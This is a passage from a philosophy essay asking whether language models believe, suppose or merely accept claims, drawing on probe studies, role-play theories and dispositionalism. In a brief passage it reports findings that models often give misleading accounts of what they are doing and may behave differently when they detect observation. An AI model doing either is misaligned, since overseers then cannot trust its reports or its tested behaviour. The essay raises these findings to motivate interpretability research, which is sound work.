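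A human Othello player considering a move has two boards in mind, the one on the table and the one the move would produce. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in this way. So the model may represent the current board without being able to suppose a different one. The five conditions wouldn't separate a human player's two boards either, because the board she supposes also guides her move and has the right structure.

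Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representation isn't enough for belief, which also requires stable dispositions to act. In a footnote they ask whether a model must tag sentences as true or false and use the tag to work out what to write. But a tag that meant "true on the current assumption" would also pass that test. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes that researchers build "thought logs", running records of a system's propositional attitudes, and the same problem affects them. A truth direction could help researchers fill in the claims in such a log, but not determine whether the model believed each claim or only supposed it.

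Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One of their replies is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. This could explain why Gemma gave different answers about chakras in different conversations. But in the scripted argument about consciousness, the probe's readings swung back and forth within one conversation as Gemma changed sides. Explaining this the same way would require a new agent at every turn, and its beliefs wouldn't last long enough to explain much.

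Their other reply is that a model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. Its representation of the truth should then stay the same while its answers change. This is roughly what happened when short prompts assigned a role. It didn't happen in the chakra conversation, unless Gemma kept its usual view somewhere the probe didn't detect.

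Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, give Goldstein and Levinstein better evidence of goal-directed action. Such an agent divides a task into parts, tests its work and tries something else when a plan fails. However, its goals come from the user's instructions, and it starts each session with no memory of the last. Coding agents could also be a good test of supposition. If a programmer asks one to suppose that the server has crashed and draft a recovery plan, it should write the plan without restarting the server.

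Representationalist folk mentalism is the view that models have beliefs because they have suitable internal representations. Its critics find it attractive but premature, because they think neither probes nor interventions have uncovered the right sort of representation in the most advanced models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes an intermediate position, arguing that some of what models do depends on representations like those that explain much human and animal behaviour, but leaving open whether any of these are beliefs.

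### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think that matching internal directions to attitudes is too fragile a method. They borrow an analogy from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had to see birds flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In Othello-GPT, for example, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

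Friedman and Duede's most important argument concerns acceptance, the attitude of a lawyer who takes her client's innocence as given but privately thinks him guilty. A model might accept claims in this way without believing any. Its acceptances would guide what it wrote, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, so they could pass most tests for belief. Friedman and Duede would distinguish acceptance from belief by varying the context and the stakes. Acceptance depends on both, whereas belief should stay the same across contexts and change with the evidence.

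Researchers would have to apply this test carefully, because changing the stakes also changes what a sensible believer does. Suppose an AI travel assistant is 95 per cent confident that a flight leaves at nine, and can check the time for $10. If a mistake would cost $100, relying on its belief has an expected cost of 0.05 × $100, or $5, so it shouldn't pay to check. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the expected cost is $50, so it should. The assistant behaves differently in the two cases although its confidence is the same, so researchers need to measure both its confidence and its behaviour.

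Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested only on isolated sentences can't separate belief from acceptance. But researchers have also used probes in many contexts, and found things they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. For example, both the fine-tuned Darwin and the misaligned Llama could assert some false claims without representing them as much truer than before.

Millière and Buckner describe a method for studying errors that shows how the two approaches could work together. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, then push the activation towards "singular" and see whether the model corrects the verb. The same method could be used if a user asks the travel assistant to suppose that her flight leaves at nine, and it books a real taxi. The booking alone doesn't show whether the assistant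 took the supposition to be true or misunderstood what she wanted. If a probe gives "In fact, her flight leaves at nine" a high score, and lowering the score prevents the booking, the assistant probably took the supposition to be true. If the score was low all along, it may have misunderstood her request.

Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role, though not the largest one. They also note that models often give misleading accounts of what they are doing and may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Both are good reasons to study models' internals as well.

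### Belief without a box

A dispositionalist holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. On this view, anyone who pretends that something is true may seem to count as believing it. Suppose two people are walking down the stairs of an office building after an alarm. One believes there is a fire, while the other knows it is a drill and is acting as though there were one. They walk at the same speed and use the same exit, so their behavior at that moment doesn't distinguish them.

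The two women differ in what they would do if something changed. If the first woman remembered that a colleague was asleep upstairs, she would call the fire brigade, while the second might make a joke. If someone announced that this was only a drill, the first would go back to her desk, but the second would learn nothing new. Pretending therefore involves a narrower set of dispositions, which depend on the game. A dispositionalist can describe this difference without mentioning a Possible World Box or anything else inside the two women.

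Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is sufficiently complex. On this view, a system cannot have either without the other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for example, held that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. A model without desires would then have no beliefs, however well a probe could predict truth from its activations.

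By the dispositionalist's standard, the models that Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about cakes baked at 450°F come closest to having a belief, because they relied on the figure in so many situations. The model that accepted whatever appeared between special tags in its prompt is more like the woman in the drill, because its dispositions were broad but depended on the tags. Unlike her, it didn't treat the claims as part of a game.

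Dispositions can also conflict. After Steele and colleagues changed one part of Qwen's activations, the model described a blue cup as red but still gave it to the person who was supposed to get blue things. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that the model neither clearly believed the cup was red nor clearly believed it was blue. The same could be said of people who say one thing but consistently act as if another were true.

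Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs. As Millière and Buckner explain, their argument is that models plainly answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But a person can answer a question about what would follow if Paris were in Peru. Even if her answer shows that she has some beliefs, it doesn't show that she believes Paris is in Peru. Cappelen and Dever's argument might therefore establish that a model believes something while leaving it unclear what it believes.

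### Characters and whoever plays them

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays characters, so that any "beliefs" it expresses are a character's. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up. If the user regenerates the last reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. Unlike a person playing honestly, the chatbot apparently never had one particular object in mind.

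This theory explains instability well, because different texts call for different characters. It also fits the scripted argument about consciousness, and it lets us keep using folk psychology as we do for Hamlet. We can explain why Hamlet delays by citing his beliefs, without thinking that the printed play believes anything.

Shanahan and his colleagues denied that a model has an authentic voice behind its characters, whereas Nichols and Stich's account of pretence requires a pretender with beliefs of her own. The evidence from short prompts suggests that there is sometimes something behind the character. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe could still separate a model's usual answers from those it gave as a flat-earther, which would be surprising if models represented only the current character's view of the world. Defenders of Shanahan's view could reply that the usual answers belong to another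 character, the helpful assistant that developers train models to play.

Chalmers's 2025 distinction between playing a role and realizing it bears on this reply. An actor who plays a doctor has none of the medical beliefs the part calls for, but someone who starts medical school imitating doctors and ends up diagnosing patients as they do has become a doctor. Chalmers also says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it really believes anything. If the model realizes the role of the assistant, the assistant's quasi-beliefs might belong to the model, even though training gave it that role.

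On this distinction, Llama seems to have played the fine-tuned Darwin without realizing the role. Fine-tuned models could answer as their figures would but rarely defended the figures' errors when challenged, whereas models given character training usually did. So a model may realize a role to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree seems to depend more on how the model acquired the role than on how convincingly it imitates the figure.

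The chakra conversation is hard for both sides to explain. Gemma had no special training for the role, yet both its answers and the truth direction reversed. It may have briefly instantiated a believer in chakras, or it may have played one so thoroughly that this probe couldn't detect a separate belief of its own.

### Networks without separate beliefs

An older argument, published by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon in 1990, challenges the idea that neural networks have beliefs of any kind. They argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items, so that a person can lose one and keep the rest, or act on one and not another. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief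 is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one he used.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 simple sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, and its connection strengths differed throughout. No part of the second network corresponded to the extra belief. Every judgement drew on the whole network, so it seemed to make no sense to ask which stored belief had produced an answer. They concluded that if human memory worked like this, beliefs would not exist.

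A general truth direction partly answers them. A model's judgements on many subjects share this feature, and researchers can change how a model treats one premise and see how its conclusions change. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, reached answers by combining facts it had stored separately. In principle, such a trace might show whether a model in Clouseau's position had used the information about the hotel or the information about the train.

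It is harder to argue that models have stored beliefs than active ones, because a truth direction appears only while the model is processing text. Slocum and colleagues got poor results from editing a model's parameters directly, as we would expect if a belief isn't a single item that can be swapped for another. Still, training on the documents about cakes gave models something like a new belief, even if no separate part of them stores it.

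But suppositions can be separate and active too. Clouseau might merely suppose that the hotel is closed and work out what would follow, and his supposition would be as distinct from his other thoughts as a belief would be. A truth direction that was the same for supposed and believed claims could therefore answer the 1990 argument without showing that the model believes anything. An eliminativist could accept that models represent claims separately and still deny that the models believe any of those claims.

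### How much leakage can belief survive?

People's suppositions also have some of the effects of beliefs, most obviously on emotion, so folk psychology can't require a perfect separation between the two. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes, Jerry Fodor required only that the generalisations of everyday psychology be largely true of a system's states. The paper also distinguishes two ways of deciding which functional role makes a state a belief, and the significance of an imperfect separation depends on which one is used.

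One approach, associated with David Lewis, is to collect the platitudes of folk psychology and look for whatever states fit them. These presumably include the platitude that people act on what they believe and not on what they merely suppose. A model could occasionally violate this platitude and still have beliefs, as people do. But if it did so whenever a conversation got long enough, the platitude would be false of it in much of its ordinary use.

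The other approach, psychofunctionalism, takes the role from a scientific theory of how human minds work, so the location of the leaks matters as well as their number. A man who has just watched a horror film may check the locks twice, but if someone asks him seriously whether there is a monster outside, he says no. The film affects his emotions and habits, but his answers stay accurate. In the chakra conversation, Gemma's answers to direct questions went wrong. If that conversation was a pretence, it leaked where human pretence usually leaks least. The two stories the same researchers tested had a much smaller effect, so models may come closer to the human pattern when the user has asked for fiction.

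*AI Wellbeing* also considers language agents, programs that store their plans and observations as ordinary sentences for a language model to read. Lewis's approach favours these systems because their designers intended the stored sentences to work as folk psychology says beliefs and desires do. A designer could even give an agent one list headed "Facts" and another headed "Assumptions", which would be about as close to a literal belief box as anyone could build. But the headings would separate belief from supposition only if the model treated the two lists differently. If it booked taxis based on either list, the agent would have the same attitude to both.

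Folk psychology might also be nearly right about models but lack the terms to describe their attitudes accurately. Millière and Buckner report that Chalmers wants to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which needn't share every feature of human belief and desire. One candidate is treating a claim as true in the current text, which could look like belief in one text and supposition in another. In a long conversation, it might gradually change from one to the other without anyone saying so. People do something similar when they are absorbed in a novel, although they can stop reading.
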